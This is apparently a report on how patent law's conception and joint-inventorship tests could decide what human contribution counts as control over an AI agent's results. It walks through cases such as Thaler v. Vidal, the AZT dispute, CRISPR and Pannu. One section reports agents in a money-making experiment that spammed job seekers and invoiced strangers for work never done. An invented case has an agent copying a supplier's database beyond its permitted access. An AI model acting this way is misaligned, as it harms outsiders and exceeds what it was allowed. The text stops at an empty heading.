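# What Human Contribution Counts as Real Control over an AI Agent's Results

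## The question, and why patent law has an answer to offer

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means and acting through tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or an email account. A person can start one with a single typed sentence, and hours or days later it may produce a result. "Result" here means anything the agent brings about, such as an invention, a mathematical proof or a set of fraudulent invoices. The person may want the credit and the patent if the result is valuable, and somebody will ask who is responsible if it is harmful. In either case, someone has to decide what a person must have done for the result to count as their own.

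Courts have worked on the first half of this problem in patent cases since the nineteenth century. They had to distinguish whoever supplied the solution from people who set the goal, paid for the work, or ran the laboratory and signed the papers. They designed their tests for human helpers and bosses, but the same tests are the most developed ones available for judging what a person contributed when a machine did much of the work. It is less clear how far they also apply to cases of harm.

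### How an agent's run goes

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, contrast agents with earlier generative AI. An image generator always answers a prompt with an image, though nobody can predict which one. An agent told to cut supply-chain costs without adding new vendors may renegotiate prices, reroute shipments or reschedule production, and the user learns which only during the run. The human still sets the objective and the constraints, which is why Mukherjee and Chang call the agent's autonomy partial.

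An agent is a language model inside a scaffold. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes the scaffold in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the part that gives the model tools and manages the loop of interaction. The person states a goal. The model writes a plan, or just a first step, and the scaffold carries out the first step by running code, fetching a page or sending an email. The output goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes the next step. The loop continues until the model delivers a result, uses up its budget or reaches an action it needs permission for.

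An AI agent can take many steps to reach a goal. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) contains 138 tasks drawn from everyday uses of AI, grouped into 32 scenarios. The scenarios take on average 90 tool calls, a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and hours of running time. The run could have gone differently at each of those calls, and the person who typed the goal may have seen none of them.

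How long agents can work alone is hard to state. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled humans. METR warns against reading it as the time an agent spends unattended, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also has limits as a measure of difficulty. In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the models' abilities as getting harder to measure.

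AI agents run for widely varying lengths of time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Claude worked for 11 days with limited human guidance to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. A rule about credit or blame that considers only whether someone used an agent will treat a programmer who reads and redirects the work every minute the same as a person who comes back after a week and a half.

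A short goal can also leave nearly everything open, including whether the agent does harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which a start-up gave seven agents, each running on a different leading model, $300, an unlocked computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible". They ran for 72 hours. The agent on Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its service providers blocked it. It then switched to payment requests and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though the company voided the invoices at once. The agent on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Almost all the agents spent most of their time idle, and none earned anything. This was a demonstration, not a controlled study, and differences between the models must explain much of the variation in their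 behavior. But all seven agents received the same directive, which did not mention invoices or job seekers.

### Control, contribution, credit, blame, liability

People say someone is "behind" a result without distinguishing between several things, including control and contribution. Control is the ability to set a direction, correct it or stop the run. Contribution is what a person put in. A chemist who writes a detailed brief and then leaves on holiday has contributed a good deal but has no control while she is away. If her colleague watches the run and can stop it at any time, he has control, though he may have contributed nothing if he never steps in.

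Credit is deserved recognition for a good result, and blame is deserved censure for a bad one. Liability is the legal duty to answer or pay for harm, and the law often imposes it without blame. For example, an employer pays for the damage when an employee drives carelessly on the job, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. When an AI agent does harm, someone can always be made to pay under the law, but there may not be anyone who deserves censure. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an autonomous system does harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions of blame. They and many lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for control strong enough to make a human properly answerable.

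This report also distinguishes four human roles around an agent. The prompting human gives the agent its goal or instructions. The supervising human watches it, approves its steps or can stop it. The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use in an organisation or service. One person can fill several of these roles, and in a small firm often will.

### The patent law this takes

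A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Its claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define what the owner can stop. Each claim consists of separate limitations. A claim to a medicine might have three: a tablet that contains a certain compound, a dose between 5 and 20 milligrams, and a coating that dissolves only in the gut. A rival who sells the tablet without the coating does not literally infringe the claim.

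US law defines the inventor as the individual "who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention". Courts look for conception, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. They distinguish this from reduction to practice, which is building and testing the invention or filing a patent application that fully describes it. They use ordinary skill, the competence of a typical practitioner in the field, to separate the two. A technician who follows a clear design with ordinary skill is not an inventor, even though the work is necessary.

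Patent claims make it easier to decide who contributed what than it is in other fields. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can sort human from machine contributions after a long exchange between a user and an agent, since each side's next move depends on the other's last one. They conclude that the law may have to treat the two kinds of contribution as equivalent. Their worry has force for a novel or a research report, which has no agreed list of parts, but a patent's claims provide such a list. A court can take the compound, the dose and the coating one by one and ask whether a particular person had each in mind, and when, without deciding what percentage of the whole was human. The evidence needed to answer those questions may still be missing.

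Getting the inventor wrong is expensive because ownership flows from inventorship, as the patent lawyer Matthew Carey points out in *How Agentic AI Is Testing The Limits Of Patent Law* (2025). He warns that if no human contributed enough, the invention could be unpatentable and pass into the public domain, free for competitors to use. A company normally owns its employees' inventions because they assign their rights to it, and someone who invented nothing has no rights to assign. Leaving out a true co-inventor is also risky. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent may license it without asking the others, so an outsider who later proves a share in the invention can sell a licence to the company's rival. Because so much money is at stake, parties to patent disputes have litigated the boundary between helping and inventing in great detail.

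### DABUS and what *Thaler v. Vidal* left open

Stephen Thaler, a US technologist who builds and runs an AI system he calls DABUS, made the best-known attempt to patent inventions without a human inventor. In July 2019 he filed two US patent applications, for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container", and listed DABUS as the sole inventor on both. In place of the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He signed the required inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf and attached a document purporting to assign DABUS's rights to him.

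Thaler also maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and that any skilled person could have put the ideas in DABUS's output into practice. He insisted that he should not be named as an inventor, whereas most people who argue about inventorship want to be.

The US Patent and Trademark Office treated the applications as incomplete and asked Thaler to identify a valid inventor. He refused, sued and lost. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, affirmed that an inventor must be a natural person. The court relied almost entirely on the word "individual", which the Patent Act uses to define an inventor. The Supreme Court had already held that in a statute this word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the court found no such indication in the Act. The Act refers to the individual as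 "himself or herself", never "itself", and calls for inventors to swear to what they believe.

Thaler replied that other parts of the Act use the word "whoever", which is broad enough to include machines. The court answered that corporations can infringe patents under that word, but that this has no bearing on who can invent. Thaler also argued that AI-generated inventions should be patentable to encourage innovation and disclosure, but the court dismissed this as speculative and unsupported by the text.

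*Thaler v. Vidal* held that a machine cannot be an inventor, but it did not decide when the machine's user can be one. The court expressly put aside "inventions made by human beings with the assistance of AI". It did not need to say how much a human must do, because the patent office had not disputed Thaler's account and the judges assumed that he had conceived nothing. So no one examined whether Thaler, who had built the system, run it and read its output, might have been the inventor himself.

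Other countries mostly reached the same conclusion. By August 2022, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), South Africa had granted a DABUS patent, an Australian decision in Thaler's favour had been overturned on appeal, and the European, British and Chinese offices accepted only natural persons as inventors. Carey attributes the South African grant to procedural grounds, so it is weak evidence that anyone there considered AI inventorship and approved of it. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but it let the application proceed with the human applicant listed as inventor instead.

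### Testing a contribution or naming a person

The Swiss outcome raises a choice that recurs throughout this subject, between a substantive-contribution test and a nominal designation. A substantive-contribution test assigns credit or blame according to what a person did, knew or could change. A nominal designation assigns the result to a named person regardless of what that person contributed. Replacing a machine's name with a human's is substantive if someone first checks that the human did enough. If any willing human could have been named, the change is nominal.

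Nominal designation often rests on a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a particular purpose, whether or not it is. The fiction can still be useful, because a named person is easy to identify and anyone who has been harmed at least knows whom to contact. It becomes a problem when people treat the name or signature as proof that the person invented the drug or was in charge of the agent.

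In practice the two approaches mix. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the ordinary test of conception to people who invent with AI, which the Federal Circuit had left as an open question. Under it, examiners must also reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. But the office generally presumes that the humans named on an application are the true inventors, so this substantive standard usually works much like a nominal one. An applicant in Thaler's position who listed himself as the inventor would pass unless someone had a reason to question it.

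### An invented case

In a fictional case, a drug company uses an AI agent, bought from an outside developer, to look for new medicines. After several days the agent produces a molecule that no one has made before and that works well in the laboratory. During the search, the agent also copies a supplier's entire database of chemical compounds, although the company has permission only to look up single entries. Five people at the company are involved in the run.

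- The goal-giver, who heads the research programme, typed one sentence asking the agent to find a new drug for a particular disease.
- The specifier, a chemist, wrote a detailed brief to go with it. The brief named the protein to target, the chemical core to build on and the side effects to avoid. It did not describe the finished molecule.
- The approver received the agent's permission requests while it ran and clicked through all of them. One was a request to export records from the supplier's database.
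- The selector looked at the forty candidate molecules that the agent delivered and picked one for the laboratory to make and test.
- The named person signed the forms, both the inventor's declaration for the patent and the company's own record of who is responsible for the agent, and did nothing else.

The company applies for a patent on the molecule. A month later the supplier discovers the copying and wants to know who did it.

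## Conception: who had the definite idea of the solution

The head of research and the chemist at the drug company could both say that the new molecule was their idea. A US court would ask whether either of them had conceived it. Courts still use a definition of conception from an 1890 patent treatise, and judges have worked out its meaning case by case, mostly in disputes about drugs and genes.

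### What the idea must contain

In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), the Federal Circuit described a definite idea as "a particular solution to the problem at hand", in contrast to a general goal or a research plan. For example, "a malaria drug that children can take once a week" is a goal, and a proposal to screen ten thousand compounds from sea sponges until one kills the parasite is a research plan. A named compound, at a stated dose, in a syrup, is a solution, and someone can conceive it before anyone tests it.

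An idea is permanent once it has stopped changing, so an inventor who redesigns the central component after each failed experiment does not have a permanent idea yet. A complete idea includes every feature of the claim. In the three-part tablet claim, a person who thought of the compound and the dose but never the coating has not conceived the tablet. The idea must also be clear enough for a typical practitioner to carry it out "without extensive research or experimentation".

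Conception happens in someone's head, so courts want corroboration, preferably a document written at the time that describes the invention well enough for others to make it. The document is only evidence of the conception.

### AZT

*Burroughs Wellcome* concerned AZT, the first widely used drug against HIV. In mid-1984 scientists identified the virus as the cause of AIDS, and the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began to look for a treatment. It tested compounds against two mouse viruses of the same general type. Samuel Broder's team at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had a better test. It used live HIV and a line of human immune cells in which the team could see whether a compound stopped the virus. Broder agreed to test the company's compounds under code names.

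On October 29, 1984 a Burroughs Wellcome scientist, Janet Rideout, picked AZT and several other compounds for the mouse tests. AZT worked at low concentrations, and in December she and four colleagues met to discuss a patent. On February 4, 1985 the company sent Broder a sample labelled only "Compound S". Two days later the company had a draft British patent application for using AZT against HIV. Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya then tested Compound S and found it highly active against the virus. Broder telephoned the company with the result on February 20, and it filed the application in March. That summer Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, reported from the first study in patients that AZT could raise the number of T-cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys.

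The patents named only the five company scientists. In 1991 the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories sought approval to sell its own AZT. Barr admitted that its product would infringe the patents unless the NIH scientists were joint inventors. If they were, the government would co-own the patents and could license them, and it had already given Barr a licence. NIH sided with Barr. Its director said its scientists had made "vital contributions" and deserved to be named, according to Citeline's *Barr Labs Granted Nonexclusive AZT License by NIH*.

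Barr and a second generic drug company, Novopharm, argued that in an unpredictable field an inventor has only a hope until an experiment gives reason to believe the idea will work. They said the mouse tests predicted little about HIV in humans. The court rejected this argument because an inventor need not know that the invention will work, and the inventor's belief that it will is irrelevant to conception.

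The decisive evidence was the draft application, in which the company's scientists had named the compound, whose structure chemists already knew, and described how to prepare it as a medicine and give it to a patient. The doses in the draft matched those the US drug regulator later approved. Barr and Novopharm conceded that a skilled person could follow the draft. The court therefore held that the company's inventors had a complete idea before NIH reported anything, and it upheld five of the six patents with their original inventors.

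The judges wrote that Broder and Mitsuya of NIH were not just a "pair of hands" and that very few other people could have interpreted the tests. This seems to conflict with the rule that the work remaining after conception may require only ordinary skill. The best way to reconcile the two is to separate using the invention from finding out whether it works. Any competent drug maker could have put AZT in a capsule and any doctor could have prescribed it, but testing whether it did any good required rare expertise.

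The sixth patent claimed a method of increasing a patient's T-cell count by giving AZT. The company's draft had not mentioned a possible rise in the count, but the company argued that the rise follows inevitably once the drug holds back the virus. The majority held that the named inventors must actually have had the effect in mind, and that it was not enough that a skilled person could have thought of it. The evidence on this point conflicted, so the court sent the patent back to the trial court. The company's experts testified that people in the field expected immune function to recover, and its plan for the patient study called for monitoring T-cells. But Broder testified that nobody knew whether T-cells could recover, since an earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV without raising the count.

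Judge Lourie dissented on this patent. He compared the majority's view to treating aspirin's relief of pain as one invention and the mechanism behind that relief as another. His objection has practical force because two patents on the same pill could end up with different owners. But the majority's method follows from the way claims work, since each claim defines its own invention and someone can conceive one without the other. The Antiviral Agents Bulletin (1996) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the generic companies' appeals, which left the ruling on the main patents in force.

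### Work that counts for the inventor

Because Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had already conceived the invention, the NIH tests "inured to the benefit" of the company, in the court's phrase, as if it had run them itself. Lourie explained that this was no judgement on the quality of the NIH scientists' work. They were not inventors, whatever they contributed, because the invention already existed when they started.

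The order of events therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the company had sent Broder its whole collection of compounds and asked him to find one that stopped HIV. He might have run the same test on AZT and got the same result, but the company would have had no earlier idea for his work to confirm.

Courts apply the same order when one party accuses another of taking its invention. In *Cooper v. Goldfarb* (1998), the Federal Circuit required the accuser to prove that it had already conceived the invention and had communicated that conception to the other party. Someone who communicated only a problem or a hope of solving it cannot meet this test.

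An AI agent's work can benefit a person in the same way. A chemist who already has a particular molecule in mind can tell an agent to simulate it, plan its synthesis and order the ingredients, and still be the inventor. The chemist's claim to be the inventor is harder to defend if the agent supplied the molecule.

### When the idea arrives only with the result

Sometimes nobody has a complete idea until an experiment succeeds. Patent lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The best-known example is *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), a dispute over the gene for a human protein. The people claiming an early conception date knew what the gene did and had a strategy for finding it, but they did not know its sequence. The Federal Circuit held that conceiving a chemical substance requires knowing its specific structure and a workable method of making it, not just its biological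 effect. The court also gave weight to the fact that others had tried the suggested strategy and failed.

Barr and Novopharm had relied on such cases, and the *Burroughs Wellcome* judges explained why those cases did not apply. An unpredictable field does not by itself delay conception until the experiment succeeds; the idea must also be incomplete until then. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), two parties each claimed to have invented the use of two known compounds as insecticides. For at least one of the compounds, neither party had in mind which insects it would kill or how to apply it until the test results came in, so neither had conceived that use before the tests.

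Burroughs Wellcome had identified the compound but did not yet have proof that it worked, whereas the claimants in *Amgen* knew only what the compound should do. A person who asks an AI agent for a drug against a disease is in the same position as the *Amgen* claimants.

### CRISPR and the work that followed the idea

It can be hard to tell whether scientists in the months after a claimed conception were confirming their idea or still looking for it. This was the central difficulty in the long dispute over CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing system in which a protein, Cas9, cuts DNA at a place specified by an RNA guide. The dispute was between the University of California, the University of Vienna and the microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier on one side and the Broad Institute, Harvard and MIT on the other. Both sides claimed a version that uses a single fused guide and works in eukaryotic cells,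 the kind that plants and animals have. The applications date from 2012, when US patents still went to the first to invent, so the date of conception could decide the case.

On March 1, 2012, Martin Jinek of the California team drew the system in his notebook, with the protein, the linked RNA and the label "target DNA in mammalian cell". In June the team presented and published results showing that the system cut DNA in a test tube. The Broad team had the system working in eukaryotic cells by October 5. The California team dates its success in such cells to October 31, so it needed to show that it had conceived the invention before the Broad team succeeded.

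The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, ruled for the Broad side in 2022, relying heavily on emails in which the California scientists had expressed doubts and disappointment. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in *Regents v. Broad* in May 2025. White & Case's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standard for Patent Conception in Ongoing CRISPR Dispute* quotes the court's holding that the Board had wrongly required the scientists "to know their invention would work". Their doubts mattered only if they had led to substantive changes to the original idea. The court told the Board to consider whether a person of ordinary skill could have done the remaining work, how other laboratories had fared, and whether the California scientists had described or used routine methods.

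The California side lost again in March 2026. In the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Priority* (2026), the judges found that the typical practitioner was a research scientist with a doctorate who knew the routine techniques but was less capable than the laboratories that succeeded quickly. Such a person would have needed instructions the California team had not yet worked out. Several laboratories got the system working within months of the June publication, but at least some had lengthened the guide RNA first, and two experienced groups working with the California team on zebrafish and worms failed repeatedly.

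The Board again held the team's emails against it, this time because they proposed changing the RNA design. On October 11 Jinek suggested exploring "alternatives to our first-generation RNA design", and his colleague Jennifer Doudna agreed. On October 24 she wrote that the problem lay with the RNA. California replied that the team had kept using its original guide design throughout, and that talk of alternatives proved nothing. The Board answered that the team had been trying other designs as well. It also held that the idea had to include everything the system needed to cut DNA in eukaryotic cells, even if the claim did not list it. It treated the team's seven months of diligent work as a sign that the team had lacked something ordinary skill could not supply.

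Lawyers disagree about nearly every step of this. Noonan (2026), in *The Decision on Priority*, objected that the Board had decided without an oral hearing and had paid little attention to the Federal Circuit's criticism. The law professor Jacob Sherkow (2025), in *A “Bare Hope of A Result”*, thought the Federal Circuit was wrong. He argued that conception concerns what was in the inventors' minds, and that other people's success in the laboratory reveals little about that. In Shapiro's *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites ‘Conception’ Debate*, Noonan defended using others' successes as evidence of when the conception was complete. Sherkow replied that if you doubt your invention and others get it to work, "maybe others invented your invention."

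Sherkow's remark applies especially to users of AI agents. When an agent turns a short request into a working result, its success is not evidence that the user already had the solution in mind. The outcome on remand is also relevant, even if Noonan is right about its faults. Scientists who had drawn every main component of the system still failed to prove conception of its use in eukaryotic cells, and a person who has typed one sentence has much less evidence to offer.

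### Why a goal is not a conception

The argument against the goal-giver can now be set out in full.

1. An inventor must have had a definite idea of every limitation in the claim. This is the requirement that the idea be complete.
2. A claim to a new molecule includes the molecule's structure. *Amgen* adds that the inventor must also have a workable way of making it.
3. The goal-giver asked for a new drug against a particular disease. That sentence contains no structure, and nothing suggests that the goal-giver had one in mind and left it out.
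4. Getting from the sentence to the structure took extensive research, which the agent did.
5. So the goal-giver had not conceived the molecule when the run began.

Courts have rejected ideas much more specific than this one. The National Law Review describes *Dawson v. Dawson*, in which the University of California, San Francisco argued that a Dr Dawson had conceived a topical antibiotic treatment on his own. The patent claim required, among other things, 0.01% to 1.0% of a certain type of antibiotic. The Federal Circuit found that his idea of developing a product "like" an existing one was not yet a particular solution.

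The claim that the search took extensive research is the easiest to dispute. If a typical chemist can now obtain a candidate drug by asking an agent, perhaps asking has become part of ordinary skill, and little research remains for the human to do. The CRISPR remand suggests an answer, because the Board judged the remaining work by what a typical practitioner could do and refused to infer ordinary skill from the success of exceptional laboratories. By the same reasoning, an agent that outperforms typical chemists does not make its own search ordinary. That answer will weaken if every typical chemist comes to have such an agent. Even then, the person who gave the agent its goal would not have had the structure in mind. The judges sent the sixth AZT patent back to the trial court because they refused to substitute what a skilled person could have worked out for what the named inventors had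 thought.

For inventions other than molecules, the line is less clear. A person might ask an agent to design a bicycle brake that uses the rider's own weight to press the pads, and leave it to choose the levers and springs. If a typical engineer could routinely work out those parts and the claim covers only the general arrangement, the prompt may contain the whole invention. The length of a prompt does not show whether it contains a complete idea, since even a long one may only describe desired results.

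### Ideas from others

Courts have long allowed inventors to use help from others, including ideas. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), a case about the telegraph, the Supreme Court said that taking advice did not reduce Samuel Morse's rights, and that it made no difference whether an inventor got information from books or from talking to experts. The Federal Circuit accepted in *Shatterproof Glass v. Libby-Owens Ford* (1985) that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", and it repeated the Supreme Court's point in *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997). A defender of the goal-giver can ask why an idea from a machine should be treated differently, especially when the machine has no rights to assert.

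It need not be any different, but that does not help the goal-giver. These precedents protect a person who conceived an invention from losing it because others helped, but they do not make someone who received a finished invention its inventor. If the head of research had given the same sentence to a newly hired chemist, who came back a month later with the molecule, the chemist would be the inventor and not the head of research, however large the budget. The head of research makes the same contribution when an agent takes the chemist's place. The only change is that the source of the idea cannot be named as the inventor, and the definition of conception has no provision that passes the title to a human instead.

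### The patent office's tool analogy

The USPTO relied on the same precedents in its November 2025 guidance, which replaced 2024 guidance that had applied the test for joint inventors. The office now calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says they may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the human who conceived the invention.

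Laboratory equipment does not usually give its user a complete and specific solution, but the drug company's agent did. Whether the office's analogy to laboratory equipment is compatible with the conception standard in such a case depends on what the office means by it. If it means only that the machine is not an inventor, there is no conflict. The agent is a tool, the person who set the goal conceived nothing, and the company may have a valuable molecule with no inventor and no valid patent. If the office means that a user conceives whatever the tool produces, the analogy would abolish the standard, because anyone who started an agent would have conceived whatever it found, including things that would astonish them.

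The office's wording favours the narrower meaning, because it refers to tools used by a human inventor "who conceived the claimed invention", so a person must still have done the conceiving. But the office also asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations" of the claim, clearly enough that someone of ordinary skill could do the rest. That test makes the narrower meaning less certain, because anyone who reads the agent's final report has that knowledge within minutes, and a competent chemist could then make the molecule.

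There are two reasons against treating the reader of the report as the inventor in this way. The traditional definition refers to the "formation" of an idea in the inventor's mind, which is hard to apply to copying an idea from a page. Also, a person who learned the complete invention from a human colleague would not be its inventor, so learning it from a machine should not be enough either, since the guidance applies the same standard with or without AI. The office comes close to saying so for plant patents, which cover new plant varieties and require the inventor to have both contributed to creating the plant and appreciated what was new about it. However, plant patents rest on a separate section of the statute, and the office does not explain what happens with ordinary patents when the AI supplies the entire solution. Recognising the value of an unexpected result may still involve some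 thought, but it is a different contribution from having had the solution in mind.

### The goal-giver and the specifier

The person who set the goal did not conceive the molecule. Choosing the disease may have been the most important business decision in the project, and it may have taken years of experience, but it defined the problem without specifying a solution.

The specifier came much closer to conceiving the molecule. The protein target and side effects in her brief narrow the search, but they describe what the drug should do, not its structure. The brief also gives a chemical core, which is part of the molecule itself. But thousands of molecules may share a core, and the groups of atoms attached to it often determine whether a compound is effective, toxic or inactive. If a typical chemist would have needed a long search to get from the brief to the finished structure, the brief was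 a good research plan, and the specifier had not conceived the molecule either.

Her position would be considerably stronger if she had drawn five complete molecules, each with a known method of making it, and asked the agent which one worked best. The agent's role would then have resembled Broder's, because it would have tested ideas she already had. It could also help her if the company worded its patent claim to cover a method of treating the disease by blocking the chosen protein with compounds built on the chosen core. If that method is new, and typical chemists could make suitable compounds and find a dose by routine work, her brief could corroborate a complete conception of the method, much as the draft application did for AZT.

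But the company wants to patent the molecule, and the specifier had only its core in mind. The agent supplied the rest of the structure.

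## Joint inventorship: how much of the idea is enough

The specifier did not qualify as the sole inventor because a sole inventor must have had the whole invention in mind. Joint inventors each need to have thought of only part of it. If a human colleague had read her brief and worked out the rest of the molecule, the two of them might have shared the patent, provided her part was large enough. US courts decide whether a contribution is large enough using three conditions known as the Pannu factors.

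### The three factors

Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, designed an artificial lens for surgeons to implant after removing a cataract. The supports on existing lenses had pointed ends that snagged on delicate tissue, so he put a rounded loop on each end. In October 1980, six months after applying for a patent, he met William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer. Link suggested making the whole lens, supports included, from one piece of plastic. Pannu then filed a second application, for a one-piece lens with snag-resistant ends, and named only himself as inventor. When his lawyers later offered Link's company a licence, Link replied that the single piece had been his suggestion.

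Pannu sued another manufacturer, Iolab, which argued that the patent was invalid because it left out Link. The trial judge kept that question from the jury, and Pannu won about $670,000. The Federal Circuit, in *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), set the judgment aside and listed what a joint inventor must do:

- play a significant part in conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
- contribute something "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention;
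- do more than explain to the real inventors what people in the field already know.

Pannu had conceded that the one-piece idea came from Link, so a jury could find that Link was a joint inventor. The court did not hold that he was, and it declined to consider how much the one-piece design mattered. Iolab also argued that Link was the only inventor, since Pannu had described his loops in letters to manufacturers before the two men met. The court disagreed, because Pannu had contributed his own idea to a shared design and had not simply told Link about the state of the art. In an earlier case, *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems*, the alleged co-inventor lost because he had done little more than tell the inventors what was known and which products they could buy.

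Link's suggestion fits in one sentence, and so does the goal-giver's prompt. The difference is that Link's sentence described part of the lens.

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) explains the mention of reduction to practice as a reference to cases like *Amgen*, in which nobody has a complete idea until an experiment succeeds. It rejects the broader reading that would count people who only build and test as joint inventors.

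### What makes a contribution significant

The size of one man's contribution decided a dispute over a bacon patent. The food company Hormel had patented a two-step method for precooking bacon. The first step warms the meat until melted fat coats it, which keeps condensation from washing away the salt and flavour, and the second cooks it in a hotter oven. While developing the process, Hormel had met David Howard of Unitherm, a maker of cooking equipment. Unitherm, by then called HIP, sued to have Howard named as an inventor. The trial judge credited Howard with the idea of doing the first step in an infrared oven, partly because three of Hormel's inventors testified that they had not thought of it.

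The Federal Circuit reversed this decision in *HIP, Inc. v. Hormel Foods Corporation* (2023). The patent's description mentioned infrared ovens once, as an alternative to a microwave. Only one claim listed them, alongside microwaves and hot air, and none of the examples or figures used one. The judges found the idea of preheating with infrared "insignificant in quality" next to an invention built around a microwave. A joint inventor must meet all three conditions, so the judges did not decide whether the idea was already well known, as Hormel argued.

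One weakness of this approach is that the court measured importance by the text of the patent, which applicants write. A company can make a helper's idea look minor by listing it among alternatives. It can also focus its claims on its own people's ideas.

Gordon Freeman and Clive Wood contributed to a much larger invention, a type of cancer treatment that frees the immune system to attack tumours. In the early 1990s, Tasuku Honjo of Kyoto University had discovered PD-1, a receptor on T cells. He suspected that it restrained the immune response but did not know what bound to it. Freeman, at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, found a promising sequence in a database, and he and Wood, at the company Genetics Institute, showed that the molecule, later called PD-L1, binds to PD-1. Wood gave Honjo the first experimental confirmation that this binding restrains T cells. Freeman directed experiments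 showing that several kinds of tumour carry PD-L1, which lets them escape attack. The three men exchanged data and materials for about a year.

Honjo's group then ran further experiments on mice without Freeman or Wood. Honjo patented methods of treating cancer with antibodies that block the binding, without naming either collaborator as an inventor. Ono Pharmaceutical, which owned his rights, argued that the conception came from the mouse experiments in October 2000, in which Freeman and Wood had played no part. In *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute v. Ono Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd.* (2020), the Federal Circuit held that Freeman and Wood were joint inventors. Joint inventors need not be present at every step, and the law sets no explicit minimum for the size of a contribution. Ono also argued that work the collaborators had already published could not count. The court answered that complex inventions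 often grow from partial contributions over time, and that the work had been published only a few weeks before the claimed conception.

A patent claim can leave out an insight that all its listed limitations depend on. One of Honjo's patents covers antibodies against PD-1, and its claims never mention PD-L1. The court still counted the work on PD-L1, because nobody would have had a reason to block PD-1 without knowing that something bound to it and restrained the T cell. It called the two men's discoveries "significant building blocks". Howard lost even though Hormel's claim named the infrared oven. The difference is that the bacon process works without infrared.

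However, contributing something the treatment depended on is not enough to make someone an inventor. The treatment also depended on laboratory space and salaries, and paying for those does not count. Freeman and Wood, by contrast, supplied knowledge about how the solution worked.

### A small part, a share in everything

Once someone qualifies as a joint inventor, the size of their contribution hardly matters to ownership. InBae Yoon, a doctor, wanted to make a safer trocar, the sharp instrument surgeons use to open a path into the abdomen for cameras and tools. He worked for about eighteen months with Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician he did not pay. After they stopped working together, Yoon patented the safety trocar in his own name without telling Choi. Yoon's licensee, Ethicon, sued U.S. Surgical for infringing two of the patent's fifty-five claims. U.S. Surgical found Choi and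 bought a licence from him for $300,000, plus up to $100,000 a year for ten years if it won the case.

In *Ethicon, Inc. v. United States Surgical Corporation* (1998), the Federal Circuit agreed that Choi had conceived parts of two claims, though not the two in the lawsuit. For one claim, he had the idea of running a blunt safety probe through the shaft and out of an opening in the blade. His sketches from the time supported him, while the trial court found that Yoon had altered and backdated documents. As a joint inventor, Choi presumptively owned an undivided share of the entire patent, not just of the claims he had contributed to. All owners must normally join a suit for infringement, and Choi would not, so the case against U.S. Surgical could not proceed.

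Judge Newman dissented, pointing out that before 1984 a person in Choi's position could not have been a joint inventor, because each joint inventor had to share in the whole invention. Congress relaxed the rule to help research teams after courts had struck down their patents over who had contributed to which claim. In her view, changing the rules for naming inventors did not give Choi rights to the fifty-three claims he had not contributed to. She has a strong case on fairness, but under the majority's rule a contributor's rights depend on whether the contribution passes the threshold, since the law makes no later adjustment for its size.

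### Working together

Two people can each contribute to the same idea and still not be joint inventors. In 1985 Michael Lawson of Procter & Gamble thought of adding inner flaps to disposable diapers to stop leaks. Kenneth Enloe of its rival Kimberly-Clark had thought of it in 1982. Procter & Gamble then found that another of its employees, Kenneth Buell, had made diapers with such flaps in 1979 and 1982. It asked the court to add Buell to Lawson's patent, which would have given the company the earlier date.

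In *Kimberly-Clark Corp. v. Procter & Gamble Distributing Co.* (1992), the Federal Circuit refused to treat Lawson and Buell as joint inventors because Lawson had known nothing of Buell's work, and joint inventors need "some quantum of collaboration or connection". Little is required, and the court's examples were working under common direction, hearing a suggestion at a meeting, and reading a colleague's report and building on it. The law firm Finnegan quotes a later case, *Eli Lilly v. Aradigm* (2004), which describes inventors with "some open line of communication" during their inventive efforts or close to them in time.

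### Applying the factors to people who use AI

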